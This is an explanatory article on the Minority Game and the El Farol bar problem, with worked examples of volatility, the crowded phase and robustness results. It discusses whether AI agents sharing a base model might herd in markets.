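# The Minority Game and Crowding Among AI Agents That Share a Model

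## What is the Minority Game, and why is it compared with AI agents that share a model?

The Minority Game is a mathematical model of competition for a limited resource. In each round, an odd number of agents choose between two sides without conferring, and those on the less crowded side win. Drivers choosing between two roads into town face roughly this problem. Damien Challet and Yi-Cheng Zhang, two physicists at the University of Fribourg, introduced the game in 1997, and other physicists took it up as a simple model of financial markets. Its best-known result is that agents who learn from past rounds can share the resource worse than agents who flip coins when there are many agents and few strategies available to them.

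Researchers now use the game to study AI agents because many agents run on the same few trained models. If agents that think alike also make the same choices, the game seems well suited to studying them, since players who choose with the majority lose. In *Crowded at the Frontier*, Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026) had language models play the game to find out how much the best model is worth when many competitors also have it.

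### The El Farol bar problem

The Minority Game grew out of a puzzle about El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe, New Mexico, that had Irish music on Thursday nights. In *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality*, the economist W. Brian Arthur (1994) imagined 100 people who each decide every week whether to go. The evening is enjoyable if fewer than 60 come. They can't consult one another, and the only information they have is the attendance in past weeks.

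No forecast of attendance can be right if everybody uses it. If all 100 people expect a quiet night, they all go, and if they all expect a crowd, nobody does. So Arthur gave each agent its own small set of rules of thumb, which he called predictors. Suppose 22 people came two weeks ago and 35 came last week. One predictor repeats last week's figure and gives 35, another repeats the figure from two weeks ago and gives 22, and a third subtracts last week's figure from 100 and gives 65. Each agent acts on its most accurate predictor so far, going to the bar if the forecast is 22 or 35 and staying at home if it is 65.

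Arthur created several dozen kinds of predictor, gave each agent a random handful (6, 12 or 23, for example) and ran the model on a computer. Average attendance settled at 60, while the predictors in use kept changing. Arthur argued that errors correct themselves. If 70% of the predictors in use forecast more than 60 for a long stretch, only about 30 people would come, and the low forecasts would start to look more accurate. Chakraborti, Challet and colleagues, in *Statistical mechanics of competitive resource allocation using agent-based models*, instead attribute the average of 60 to the unbiased pool of predictors that Arthur happened to choose, not to self-organisation among the agents.

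On either reading, the result depends on agents using varied predictors. Arthur noted that if every predictor could only forecast attendance below 60, all 100 agents would show up every week. He left readers to consider what would happen if all the agents shared the same set of predictors. In *The El Farol Bar Problem*, he also says his findings hold as long as the forecasts are reasonably diverse. Agents built on one AI model come close to sharing one set of predictors, the case he left open.

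### The rules, and one round by hand

Challet and Zhang simplified the bar problem in *Emergence of Cooperation and Organization in an Evolutionary Game*. They set the capacity at half the population, so going and staying become interchangeable sides, labeled 0 and 1. Agents see only which side won, not how many chose each side. Because the sides are symmetrical, average attendance is about half and matters less than how far each round is from an even split.

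The game has N agents, with N odd so that one side is always smaller. The public history is the record of the last m winning sides, where m is the agents' memory. There are 2^m possible histories, so m = 2 gives four (00, 01, 10 and 11). A strategy is a fixed table that assigns a side, 0 or 1, to each possible history. The number of different strategies is therefore 2 raised to the power 2^m, which is 16 for m = 2, 256 for m = 3 and 65,536 for m = 4.

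Before play starts, each agent draws a few strategies at random, usually two, and keeps them for the whole game. Agents learn only by switching between their strategies. After each round, every strategy that predicted the winning side gains a point, whether or not the agent used it. Each agent then plays its highest-scoring strategy in the next round. In the version studied in *Adaptive Competition, Market Efficiency, Phase Transitions and Spin-Glasses* (Savit, Manuca and Riolo, 1997), a coin toss breaks ties.

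Take five agents with m = 2 and two strategies each. The game opens with an arbitrary history of 11, and the first four rounds go to sides 0, 0, 0 and 1. The last two winners were 0 and then 1, so the history is now 01. Agent 1 holds these two strategies:

| History | Strategy P | Strategy Q |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 1 | 0 |
| 01 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | 0 | 1 |

Strategy P named the winner in three of the four rounds and Q in two. Agent 1 therefore plays by P, looks up the row for 01 and chooses side 1. The other agents do the same with their own tables:

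| Agent | Leading strategy: score, side for 01 | Other strategy: score, side for 01 | Choice | Scores after the round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, side 1 | 2, side 0 | 1 | 3 and 3 |
| 2 | 3, side 1 | 1, side 1 | 1 | 3 and 1 |
| 3 | 2, side 0 | 1, side 1 | 0 | 3 and 1 |
| 4 | 3, side 1 | 2, side 0 | 1 | 3 and 3 |
| 5 | 2, side 1 | 1, side 0 | 1 | 2 and 2 |

Four agents are on side 1 and one is on side 0, so side 0 wins and agent 3 is the only winner. Every strategy that gave side 0 for this history gains a point, including three that nobody played. Agents 1, 4 and 5 now each have two strategies with equal scores, so each will choose between them by coin toss. The oldest entry in the history is dropped and the new winner, 0, is added, so the history becomes 10. Two agents could have won this round, since two out of five is still a minority.

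### Measuring the waste

The net vote, A, is the number of agents on one side minus the number on the other. In the round above it was 4 − 1 = 3. The number of winners is (N − |A|)/2, so a large net vote in either direction means few winners. With 1,001 agents, the best possible round has 500 winners. Challet and Zhang call a round with a single winner "a huge waste".

Over many rounds, the net vote averages about zero because neither side has a lasting advantage. The waste is reflected in how much the net vote varies. The usual measure is the volatility ratio, σ²/N, which is the variance of the net vote divided by the number of agents.

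Agents that choose by flipping a fair coin score exactly 1 on this measure, however many there are. Count each choice of side 1 as +1 and each choice of side 0 as −1, so the net vote is the sum of the N choices. Each choice averages zero and its square is always 1, so its variance is 1. The choices are independent, so their variances add up to N, and dividing by N gives 1. With five agents, this can be checked by counting. Of the 32 equally likely outcomes, 20 give a net vote of plus or minus 1, 10 give plus or minus 3, and 2 give plus or minus 5. The variance is (20 × 1 + 10 × 9 + 2 × 25)/32 = 5, and 5/5 = 1.

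This is the coin-toss benchmark, and "chance" means nothing more than this. It is a long way from the best possible result. If the agents split as evenly as they can in every round, the ratio is 1/N, and if they all pile onto one side every time, switching sides from round to round, it is N. For 101 agents the scale thus runs from about 0.01 to 101. Chakraborti and colleagues point out that coin-tossing by everyone is also a Nash equilibrium, a state in which no agent can gain by changing its own behaviour alone. That makes it a fair yardstick for agents with no means of arranging who goes where. (Savit and colleagues count the agents on one side instead of taking the difference, so coin-tossing gives a variance of N/4 on their scale.)

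The derivation leans on independence. When agents' choices move together, each pair adds a term to the variance, and Chakraborti and colleagues write σ² as N plus the sum of all these pairwise terms. Let ρ be the action correlation, the average correlation between two agents' choices in the same round. If each agent picks the two sides equally often, then

σ²/N = 1 + (N − 1)ρ.

In a large population, even a small correlation can add a lot of waste. Among 101 agents, a ρ of 0.01 doubles it. For populations that mix two models, Chong and colleagues use a longer version of the same formula, with one correlation within each group and another between the groups.

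Savit and colleagues found that the volatility ratio depends, to a good approximation, only on the ratio α = 2^m/N, the number of possible histories divided by the number of agents. The five-agent game above has α = 4/5 = 0.8. With 101 agents and m = 3, α is 8/101, or about 0.08. Yeung and Zhang (2008), in *Minority Games*, give a critical value of 0.3374 for agents with two strategies each. As α falls below this value, called the efficiency transition, the game passes from an uncrowded phase, in which agents coordinate somewhat better than chance, to a crowded phase, in which many agents use the same strategies. Once α is low enough, they waste more than they would by flipping coins.

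### Copies of a base model

A base model is a trained model on which several separately deployed AI agents run. Training sets its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns a text into a response. A copy is one running instance of the base model. Two copies at rival firms have the same weights, so they share habits of reasoning, such as which patterns in a series look meaningful or which of two options seems safer. Their prompts and contexts can differ, because each firm writes its own instructions and supplies its own data, and each copy builds up its own record of what it has done. Each copy also samples separately, drawing each next word at random from a weighted list of candidates, so even copies with identical prompts can give different answers.

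These differences can be slight in an experiment, though competing firms would usually differ more. Chong and colleagues give every agent the same explanation of the rules and the same list of recent winning sides. They also show each agent its own recent choices and payoffs and its total score, and ask for at most three sentences of thought before it chooses. The copies differ only in their private records and in sampling, and no agent learns which model the others run on.

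A copy's weights and prompt, rather than a strategy table, determine its probability of choosing each side after a given history. More importantly, agents in the standard game differ because each randomly draws its own strategies before play begins, whereas copies all received the result of what was in effect a single draw, the training run.

Challet and Zhang simulated something close to agents sharing a model in their first paper. They regularly replaced the worst player with a clone of the best, which had the same strategies but started with all scores at zero. When they let one of the clone's strategies mutate, the swings in attendance shrank over time. With perfect cloning, the population filled up with copies of a single player. The clones could still choose differently because their running scores differed, yet the result was "tremendous waste". The paper plots this result but doesn't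 quantify it, so it is more useful as a warning than as an estimate.

Financial regulators have a similar worry. In a letter to lawmakers quoted in Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026), Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, wrote that the Bank's tests would focus on "herding" that could make selloffs worse. In November the Bank's Financial Policy Committee examined what could happen when multiple AI agents respond to similar information, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

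### The inference under test

Using the Minority Game to forecast how AI agents will behave takes a five-step argument, and any one step can fail even if the others hold.

1. The game's result is robust. The worse-than-chance outcome comes from agents who follow one particular learning rule, and it has to survive reasonable changes to that rule before it can predict anything about agents of another kind.

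2. The result survives correlated strategies. The theory assumes that agents draw their strategies independently, which is just what copies do not do. If all copies simply make the same choice, the waste follows from the formula for ρ, and the crowded phase plays no part in it. A forecast based on the crowded phase needs more: agents with similar strategies who still adapt, and who do worse because they adapt.

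3. Copies really do act alike, even when it costs them. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) reports that two copies of one model tend to settle on the same action. This helps them in games that reward matching and hurts them in anti-coordination games, where agents gain by choosing differently. Those are games for two players, and private data or different instructions might pull copies apart in a larger population.

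4. Markets reward being in the minority. Someone who sells while most traders are buying tends to get a good price, which fits the game. Someone who buys shortly before a crowd of other buyers arrives also does well, and that doesn't fit.

5. The effect shows in practice. So far the official warnings mostly look ahead. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus*, from April 2025, wrote of the "potential future use" of more advanced AI trading strategies that could make firms' behaviour increasingly correlated. The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026) covers a speech by Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, who said that most current uses of AI in finance involve limited autonomy, though agents are beginning to take on more discretion in areas such as trading strategies. Crowding among copies would have to be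 large enough to stand out in real prices, where human traders and older algorithms already crowd for reasons of their own.

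## Why do adaptive agents do worse than coin-flippers when there are too many of them?

Adaptive agents in a large population do worse than coin-flippers because they learn the same thing at the same time. When a side wins after a particular history, agents raise their rankings of the strategies that picked it. The next time that history appears, most agents use those strategies, choose the same side, and lose.

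In principle, the agents could avoid this by all flipping coins. Kets (2007) notes in *The minority game* that this is the only equilibrium in which all players behave identically, so players who know they are all rational and in the same position could work it out. But a player who outguesses the others earns more than by flipping a coin, so players in a repeated game have a reason to look for patterns.

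### How waste changes with memory

Savit and colleagues measured the effect with 101 agents holding two strategies each, and varied only the memory m. For each value of m, they ran 32 games of 10,000 rounds each and gave the agents new random strategies before every game.

When agents had a short memory, the swings were far larger than coin-tossing would produce. They also varied widely between runs, depending on which strategies the agents were randomly dealt. The swings shrank as the memory grew, fell below the coin-toss level to their smallest at m = 6, and then slowly grew back towards that level. Hart and Johnson call this the Savit curve in *Crowd-Anticrowd Theory of Multi-Agent Minority Games*.

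When agents' memory m was shorter than 6 rounds, no agent won significantly more than half its rounds, but some did when m was 6 or more. Moro's *The Minority Game* shows that the average success rate is close to one half where volatility is near its minimum and well below one half where volatility is high.

The curve appears only if agents can switch strategies. *The Structure of Adaptive Competition in Minority Games*, by Manuca, Li and colleagues, tested the same game with one strategy per agent, so agents had nothing to learn. Average waste then stayed near chance regardless of how much memory agents had. With six strategies per agent, the curve reappeared, but its dip was shallower than with two.

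Savit and colleagues then varied the population from 11 to 1,001 agents. When they plotted the volatility ratio against α, the results for all population sizes fell on nearly the same curve, because the ratio depends almost entirely on α. On logarithmic axes, the curve's slope approaches −1 at small α, so halving α doubles the ratio. If memory stays fixed, doubling the number of agents therefore about doubles the waste per agent. Among coin-flippers, the typical imbalance between the sides grows only with the square root of N, so it becomes negligible as a share of a large population. In the crowded phase, the imbalance grows in proportion to N, so its share of the population doesn't shrink as agents are added.

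The single curve is an approximation that fails for very crowded games. *Memory Is Relevant In The Symmetric Phase Of The Minority Game*, by Ho, Man and colleagues, reports simulations of up to 3,232 agents, averaged over 1,000 runs for each setting. Below an α of about 0.1, the ratio depended on population size as well as α, with larger populations wasting more per agent at the same α. Results from 101 agents therefore understate the waste per agent in a large crowd.

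### The overreaction, step by step

Suppose the memory is 2 and the history is 01. About a quarter of the agents have two strategies that give side 1 for this history, and another quarter have two that give side 0, so these agents choose the same side every time 01 appears. The other half have one strategy that gives side 1 and one that gives side 0, and they use whichever has the higher score.

The first time 01 appears, the scores favor neither side, so the agents split about evenly. Suppose side 1 is slightly smaller and wins. Every strategy that gave side 1 for this history gains a point. If that point is enough to decide the choice of the agents who hold one strategy of each kind, they all choose side 1 the next time 01 appears. Together with the quarter of agents whose strategies both give side 1, they make up about 75% of the population. Side 1 loses by a wide margin, the strategies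 that gave side 0 gain a point, and the scores are level again.

| Appearance of 01 | Strategies ahead on this history | Split among 101 agents | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Neither kind | About even | Side 1, narrowly |
| Second | Those giving side 1 | About 76 on side 1, 25 on side 0 | Side 0 |
| Third | Neither kind | About even | Either side, narrowly |
| Fourth | Those giving the third round's winner | About 76 on that side, 25 on the other | The other side |

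A surge leaves about 25 winners, compared with about 46 in a typical round of coin-tossing. The net vote in a surge is about 51, or about 2,601 when squared. In the quiet rounds, the average squared net vote is about 101, the same as with coin-tossing. Averaging these two squared values and dividing by 101 gives a volatility ratio of about 13.

The same cycle runs for every history. Ho and colleagues explain that in the crowded phase each history tends to appear once in every 2^m rounds. After twice that many rounds, each side has usually won once after each history and all the strategies have equal scores, so the cycle effectively restarts. With a memory of m = 2, this takes eight rounds.

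The 75% figure is the most that two random strategies per agent can produce on average, and it applies only when the memory is very short. Other histories come up between two appearances of 01, and they also move the scores. The more of them there are, the fewer agents have strategies so closely matched that one point decides between them. The approximation that Manuca and colleagues derive puts the share of agents joining a surge, for two strategies each, at about

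½ + 0.46/√(2^m).

This gives 66% for m = 3 and 58% for m = 5, in populations large enough to keep the cycle going. It also accounts for the slope of the Savit curve. The net vote in a surge is about 0.92N/√(2^m). Squaring this, dividing by N, and halving the result because surges occur in only half the rounds gives about 0.42/α. When α approaches 1, a surge is no bigger than the ordinary random imbalance of about √N, and the cycle breaks up.

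Giving agents more strategies to choose from makes the surges worse. If every agent holds every possible strategy, no agent is committed to a side in advance, and the whole population makes the same choice every second time a history appears. Manuca and colleagues calculate that the volatility ratio is then (N + 1)/2, or 51 for 101 agents.

In the crowded phase, the agents that won most often were those whose own two strategies were most alike, regardless of which strategies the other agents held. Such agents hardly react to past results, which keeps them out of the surges. In the uncrowded phase, similarity between an agent's own strategies made no difference, and the agents that behaved least like the others did best.

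### Crowds and anticrowds

Hart and Johnson explain the whole curve, including the stretch below chance, by counting how many agents use each strategy. Their starting point is that most strategies are near-duplicates. With m = 2 there are 16 strategies, but a set of eight represents them well:

- 0000, 1100, 1010 and 0110
- 1111, 0011, 0101 and 1001

Each string lists the sides a strategy gives for histories 00, 01, 10 and 11. Every strategy in the first line has its exact opposite in the second. Any two strategies that aren't opposites agree on half the histories and disagree on the other half, so over time their choices are uncorrelated. In general this reduced space has 2^(m+1) strategies, which for m = 8 is 512 instead of about 10^77. Simulations restricted to it reproduce the main features of the full game.

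Agents using the same strategy form a crowd, and agents using its opposite form the anticrowd. Whatever the history, the two groups choose different sides, so their votes cancel and only the difference in their sizes counts. The variance of the net vote is the average of

σ² = Σ (n_R − n_R̄)²,

where n_R is the number of agents using strategy R, n_R̄ is the number using its opposite, and the sum runs over all 2^m pairs of opposites.

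Suppose 22 agents are divided between two opposite strategies. If they all flipped coins instead, they would add 22 to the variance. If 20 use one strategy and 2 use the other, they add 18², or 324. If 12 use one and 10 use the other, they add only 2², or 4. The variance can therefore be far above or well below the coin-flip level, depending on how evenly agents divide between opposite strategies.

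At small m they divide very unevenly. The strategy with the best score at any moment is the opposite of the one with the worst score. An agent uses the worst strategy only if it has nothing better, which with two random draws means that it drew that strategy twice. With eight strategies, the chance of this is 1 in 64, while the chance of holding the best one is 15 in 64. Among 101 agents, that makes a crowd of about 24 and an anticrowd of fewer than 2. Adding up the four pairs gives a variance of about 837 and a volatility ratio of 8.3. For other short memories the same count gives approximately

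σ²/N ≈ 1/(3α).

This has the same slope as the estimate from the two-step cycle, with a slightly smaller constant. At m = 2 the theory's values tend to fall towards the high end of the simulated runs because it ignores ties between strategies. It also assumes that agents draw their strategies independently, so their holdings spread evenly over the reduced space.

As the memory grows, the strategies in the reduced space eventually outnumber the agents, and more agents are left with two poor strategies. These agents have to use the opposites of popular strategies, which makes the anticrowds larger. In Hart and Johnson's simulations with m = 5, the opposite of the most popular strategy was often very popular too. The two groups cancelled much of each other's effect, so the total fluctuated less than it would have with coin-flippers. With a much longer memory, hardly any two agents use the same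 strategy or exact opposites, so they act almost independently and the total fluctuates almost as much as it would if they tossed coins.

### When the history stops being useful

Crowd sizes explain how much the agents waste. *Phase Transition and Symmetry Breaking in the Minority Game* (Challet and Marsili, 1999) instead examines whether the public history helps anyone predict the winner, and finds that the answer changes at a definite point.

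The predictability, H, measures this. It is the square of the average net vote after a given history, averaged over all possible histories. If side 0 tends to win after history 01, the average net vote for that history is not zero, so H is positive. If the average is zero for every history, H is zero and an agent can't use the last m winners to tell which side to choose.

Any predictability comes from the agents who can't change their choice. Suppose that 28 agents have two strategies that both give side 1 after history 01, while 22 have two that both give side 0. If the other 51 split evenly, side 1 has six more agents than side 0 on average, so side 0 wins more often. Strategies that give side 0 then gain points, and some of the 51 move to side 0 until the advantage disappears.

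An agent can't adjust its response to one history alone, because switching strategies also changes its choice for many other histories. So N agents must cancel 2^m separate imbalances, though each agent can only vary how often it uses one strategy or the other. Unless there are enough agents per history, some imbalances remain and certain strategies stay better than others. Some agents then settle on one strategy for good, and Challet and Marsili call these agents "frozen". As α falls, the share of frozen agents drops to zero at the point where predictability vanishes.

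They located this efficiency transition in simulations at an α of about 0.34, or roughly three agents for every possible history. Challet, Marsili and Zecchina calculated a more precise value of 0.3374 in *Statistical mechanics of systems with heterogeneous agents*. Their calculation is for very large populations and uses a version of the game with randomly drawn histories and payoffs proportional to the net vote.

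The transition also lies close to the minimum of the Savit curve. Savit and colleagues put the minimum nearer 0.5 because they used only whole-number memories. With 101 agents, α then jumps from 0.32 at m = 5 to 0.63 at m = 6. When Manuca and colleagues built strategy tables of intermediate sizes, they found the minimum at about 0.35.

Researchers disagree about how sharp the change is. Hart and Johnson say the term "phase transition" is not strictly correct, because crowds and anticrowds never cancel completely and volatility never reaches zero. Challet and Marsili base their argument mainly on predictability, which does reach zero, and their comparison of population sizes suggests that the change is sharp in the limit of very many agents. With 101 agents, it looks gradual. Manuca and colleagues found that, for α between about 0.28 and 0.45, some runs behaved like crowded games and others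 like uncrowded ones.

### "Efficient" does not mean good for the agents

Savit and colleagues call the crowded phase efficient in the economist's sense that nobody can profit from information that is already public. This holds for strategies that use the last m winners, because each side wins equally often after every history. Efficient doesn't mean that the agents do well as a group, and Savit and colleagues also write that "the commons suffer" in this phase.

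Both statements are true because H depends on the average net vote after each history, while waste depends on the size of the net vote in each round. In the cycle above, surges after history 01 go to side 1 about as often as to side 0. Net votes of +51 and −51 average to zero, so they add nothing to H, but each leaves only 25 winners. In general, σ² equals H plus the variation of the net vote around its average for each history. In the crowded phase H is zero, so all the waste comes from that variation.

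Challet and colleagues showed that learning in effect minimizes only H, the predictable part of the agents' collective losses, and not the total. This happens because each agent scores its unused strategies as if its own choice had no effect on the result. In an example from Kets, one side loses by a single agent. The scoring rule rewards every strategy that picked the other side, but if an agent on the losing side had used one of them, its move would have made the other side the majority.

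Even the claim that no useful information remains holds only for strategies with the same memory as the players. In a game with m = 4, Savit and colleagues found that the last four winners gave no clue to the next one, but the last five did. The regular alternation between opposite results is also a pattern that an outsider with a longer memory could exploit. Challet and Marsili therefore regard the market as truly free of such opportunities only at the transition itself. (Some physicists use the word the other way round. Yeung and Zhang call a game efficient when volatility is low and the agents share the resource well.)

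### The transition is not where play becomes worse than chance

It would also be a mistake to read 0.3374 as the point where agents start to do worse than coin-flippers. The simulations with 101 agents show why:

| Memory | α | Do the last m winners help predict the next? | Waste |
|---|---|---|---|
| m = 2 | 0.04 | No | Far above chance |
| m = 5 | 0.32 | No | Below chance |
| m = 6 | 0.63 | Yes | Lowest of the whole-number memories |
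| Very long | Large | Yes | Close to chance |

At m = 5 the game is already in the crowded phase and the history is uninformative, as Savit and colleagues reported, but the agents still waste less than coin-flippers would. The overreaction is present but weak. Manuca and colleagues measured how often a history's second appearance produced the opposite winner from its first. This happened close to 100% of the time for very short memories and about 70% of the time at m = 5, where the large bursts had disappeared.

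Play becomes worse than chance at some α below 0.32. Hung and Liaw's *Effective memory of the minority game* divides the range of α into three regions instead of two. With two strategies per agent, they find the regular two-step cycle only when α is below about 0.052, which means more than 19 agents per possible history. Volatility there is above chance. As α rises from there to the minimum of the curve, volatility falls below the chance level. The amount of waste in the crowded phase also depends on the strategies' starting scores and on how randomly agents choose between them.

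## How robust is the worse-than-chance result?

The worse-than-chance result is fragile. It holds for agents that start with no preference among their strategies, always play their best-scoring strategy and ignore their own effect on the outcome. Changing any one of these conditions can bring the waste in a crowded game below the coin-toss level, even if agents still draw their strategies independently.

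### Equal starting scores

In most simulations of the standard game, every strategy starts with zero points. Two agents that hold the same pair of strategies then always have the same scores, so they switch at the same moment. Wong, Lim and Gao, in *Effects of Diversity on Multi-agent Systems*, call identical starting scores unrealistic for markets, where traders arrive with different objectives, expectations and capital.

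They gave each agent a random head start by dividing R points at random between its two strategies. The gap between the two is typically about √R points. Each strategy still gains and loses the same points for everyone who holds it, but agents now reach the switching point at different times. After any one round, only those whose two strategies are almost level change over. For a large population with a short memory, the volatility ratio comes to about

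σ²/N ≈ 0.21 × N/R.

Wong and colleagues measure the number of agents on one side, so their figure is a quarter of the one given here. With 1,001 agents, waste falls to the chance level when R is about 210, which means a typical gap of about 15 points. If R equals the number of agents, waste is about a fifth of the chance level. Above the efficiency transition, the head starts made no difference.

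Heimel and Coolen (2001), in *Generating functional analysis of the dynamics of the batch minority game*, found a threshold in how strongly agents initially prefer one of their two randomly drawn strategies. They studied a version in which agents update their scores only after many rounds and all start with equally strong preferences. If the preference is weak, the volatility ratio grows in proportion to 1/α as α approaches zero, much as in the Savit curve. Once the preference passes a critical value, about 0.242 on the paper's scale, that outcome no longer exists and the ratio shrinks in proportion to α, so adding agents reduces the waste per agent. Simulations with 4,000 agents fit the predicted threshold, though a conclusive test would have needed an impractical amount of computing.

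*Continuous time dynamics of the Thermal Minority Game* similarly reports that the worse-than-chance region disappears when agents start with random scores. However, Wong, Lim and Gao show in *Dynamical Mechanisms in Multi-agent Systems* that a population with more varied starting scores takes more rounds to settle, because fewer agents switch strategies in each round.

### Always playing the best strategy

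Cavagna, Garrahan and colleagues (1999), in *A thermal model for adaptive competition in a market*, let agents choose between their strategies at random, with better odds for the one with the higher score. If one strategy leads the other by x points, the agent plays it with probability

1/(1 + e^(−x/T)).

The parameter T is called the temperature, by analogy with physics. At T = 0 agents always play the leader, as in the standard game. At very high T they toss a coin between their two strategies.

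Suppose that 50 of 101 agents each have two strategies that pick opposite sides, A and B, after the current history, and that the strategy picking A leads by one point for all 50. In the standard game, all 50 choose A, which produces the surge. At T = 10, each of them plays the leading strategy with probability 52.5%, so about 26 choose A and 24 choose B.

Cavagna and colleagues tested a variant in which agents can also choose the size of their bids. With 100 agents and the equivalent of α = 0.1, waste was above chance at T = 0. It fell below chance over a more than hundredfold range of temperatures, then returned to chance at very high temperatures.

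Challet, Marsili and Zecchina disputed this last finding in *Comment on: Thermal model for Adaptive Competition in a Market*. They argued that the return to chance came from simulations that ended before agents at high temperatures, who learn slowly, had learned much. They also argued that the paper's equations were wrong. In their *Reply to Comment on "Thermal Model for Adaptive Competition in a Market"*, Cavagna and colleagues rejected the criticism of the equations but accepted that the runs were too short. They noted that this strengthened their main result, because agents at any temperature above a threshold would do better than in the original game if they played for long enough. At high temperatures, that takes on the order of N × T rounds.

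Marsili and Challet later combined the two positions in *Continuum time limit and stationary states of the Minority Game*. The scores do fluctuate randomly, as Cavagna's group had said, but the method Challet's group used correctly predicts how often agents use each strategy in the long run. Marsili and Challet also confirmed that temperature affects waste in the crowded phase, so the main finding still held.

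In *Adaptive Learning and Emergent Coordination in Minority Games*, Bottazzi, Devetag and Dosi (2001) ran the thermal rule in the ordinary game with 101 simulated agents, continuing each simulation until the volatility stopped changing. With a short memory and a high temperature, the volatility ratio fell to about 0.5, because only about half the agents can change sides after any given history. These agents can offset any imbalance among the rest, but they still choose almost at random, and N/2 independent coin tosses have a variance of N/2. Bottazzi and colleagues calculate that perfectly informed, rational agents with the same strategies would do about equally well.

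A few randomizing agents aren't enough, though. In *Mixed population Minority Game with generalized strategies*, Jefferies, Hart and colleagues mixed them with standard agents in a game with N = 101 and m = 2. When the share of randomizers was below a critical value, waste stayed above chance whatever their temperature. Their formula for this critical share is 1 − 1/√V, where V is the volatility ratio of the standard game. Crowd–anticrowd theory gives a ratio of 8.3 for this game, so about 65% of the agents would have to randomize.

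### Ignoring one's own effect on the outcome

An agent in the standard game misjudges its unused strategy because it ignores its own effect on the vote. The error is easy to calculate in versions where the payoff is proportional to the net vote. Suppose an agent chose side 1 and the other agents' net vote for side 1 was B, making the total B + 1. The agent credits a strategy that chose side 0 with B + 1 points. If it had played that strategy, the total would have been B − 1, and it would have earned B − 1 points. It therefore overrates the unused strategy by 2 points whenever its two strategies disagree.

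An error of two points is small compared with a typical net vote in a large population, but it always favors the strategy not in use, so it accumulates and keeps agents switching strategies. Challet, Marsili and Zecchina found that agents who correct for this error approach a Nash equilibrium. This equilibrium has much less waste than the one in which everyone tosses coins, because agents settle into different roles.

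Dhar, Sasidevan and Chakrabarti (2011), in *Cooperation amongst competing agents in minority games*, replaced strategy tables with a simple rule that makes this correction. Agents see how many chose each side, not just which side won. Those on the smaller side stay, while those on the larger side each switch with a small probability, chosen so that the expected number of switches roughly evens out the two sides.

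Suppose 101 agents split 60 to 41. About nine should move, so each of the 60 switches with a probability of about 15%. The next split will usually be within about three agents of 51 to 50. Each round reduces the excess to roughly its square root, so a very large population still needs only a few rounds to split almost evenly.

The exact switching probability makes staying and switching equally good for an agent on the larger side, once the agent takes its own move into account. An agent on the smaller side does better by staying. So no agent can improve its chances in the next round by breaking the rule, as long as all the others follow it.

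The rule has a problem when the split is exactly 51 to 50. If nobody moves, the same 51 agents lose every time, but Dhar and colleagues show that no small switching probability is stable against a selfish agent. Their solution is for everyone to switch occasionally with a small probability, which reshuffles the winners but causes a brief imbalance. Smaller reshuffles can bring average waste per agent close to the minimum, although individuals then stay on the same side for longer.

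Every agent in this population follows the same rule, so identical reasoning alone doesn't cause crowding. The agents differ only in their last choice and their private coin tosses. In the standard game, by contrast, agents have different strategies but respond to changes in score at the same time.

### Agents that learn from their own rewards

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal coordination of resources*, replaced the strategy tables with Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning. Each of 101 agents keeps an estimate of each side's value for every possible headcount in the previous round. After playing, it uses its own reward to update only the estimate for the choice it made. All estimates start at zero, so the agents are initially identical.

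A parameter τ controls how often agents explore by choosing the side they currently rate lower. The outcome depends heavily on it:

| Exploration (τ) | Long-run result |
|---|---|
| Almost none | Repeating cycles, with waste about equal to chance |
| 0.012 to 0.24 | A 50–51 split in every round |
| 0.5 | Waste above chance |
| Above about 5 | Waste equal to chance |

With moderate exploration, these Q-learners reach the best possible split despite starting out identical. Agents in the standard game score every strategy from the public record, so two agents with the same strategies and starting scores learn the same thing. Two Q-learners that choose different sides, however, receive different rewards and update different estimates. In the best case, these differences grow into lasting preferences for opposite sides.

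At τ = 0.5, agents do worse than chance because they explore too much, which is a different cause from that of the crowded phase. More randomness therefore doesn't always help. The information agents receive also matters. Zheng and colleagues describe an earlier study of Q-learners whose attendance kept fluctuating widely, and suggest this was because the agents considered only their own past actions. The good results also took a long time to appear, and Zheng and colleagues discarded the first 50,000 rounds before measuring volatility.

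### People in the laboratory

People seem to coordinate well in small Minority Games. In *A laboratory experiment on the minority game*, Bottazzi and Devetag (2003) had fixed groups of five play for 100 rounds, and varied how much of the history players could see and how much they knew about the others' choices. They report a "quite remarkable degree of coordination". Full information about the others' choices did not significantly improve it.

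Chance is hard to beat in such small groups, because five coin-flippers produce an average of 1.56 winners per round, or 78% of the maximum of two. A similar experiment in Devetag (2007), *Competition and Coordination in Experimental Minority Games*, suggests that how much players relied on past rounds depended on how easily they could see the history.

In *The Minority Game Unpacked*, Devetag, Pancotto and Brenner (2011) used three players, each a team of three people who discussed their choice and decided by majority vote. If all three players flipped coins, 75% of rounds would have a winner. Summarizing earlier experiments, they write that people who play repeatedly coordinate efficiently even though they don't behave as Nash equilibrium predicts. In the journal version, they found that teams adapted to one another: when one team was more strategic, its competitors became more self-centered.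 They take their results as support for modeling people as reinforcement learners.

These experiments can't show whether people avoid the crowded phase, because the groups are too small to enter it. Even if players remembered only the last winning side, α would be 2/5 = 0.4 in a group of five and 2/3 in a group of three. Both values are above the efficiency transition, and the theory predicts no overcrowding above it.

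### Which of these conditions AI agents meet

The crowded phase hurts a population when many agents react to the same public record so strongly that a small change in the evidence moves a large share of them at once. The agents must also lack lasting differences that would spread out their reactions.

AI agents plausibly share the public record. Competing trading agents, for example, can all read the same prices and news. It is less clear whether they react the same way. Copies of a base model sample their answers separately, which resembles the thermal game, but this does little to vary their choices if the model is nearly certain. If it gives one side a probability of 99%, about 99 of 100 copies with the same prompt will choose that side.

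Initial preferences could worsen crowding among copies of a model. In the simulations above, they reduced crowding because they varied from agent to agent or favored strategies that each agent had drawn independently. Copies share the preferences they acquire in training, so those preferences wouldn't spread out the copies' choices in the same way.

Language models can in principle reason about their own effect on the result, and could work out something like Dhar's rule. To use the rule, they would need to know the headcounts and expect the other agents to follow it too. An agent that sees only prices and doesn't know how many copies it is competing with meets neither condition.

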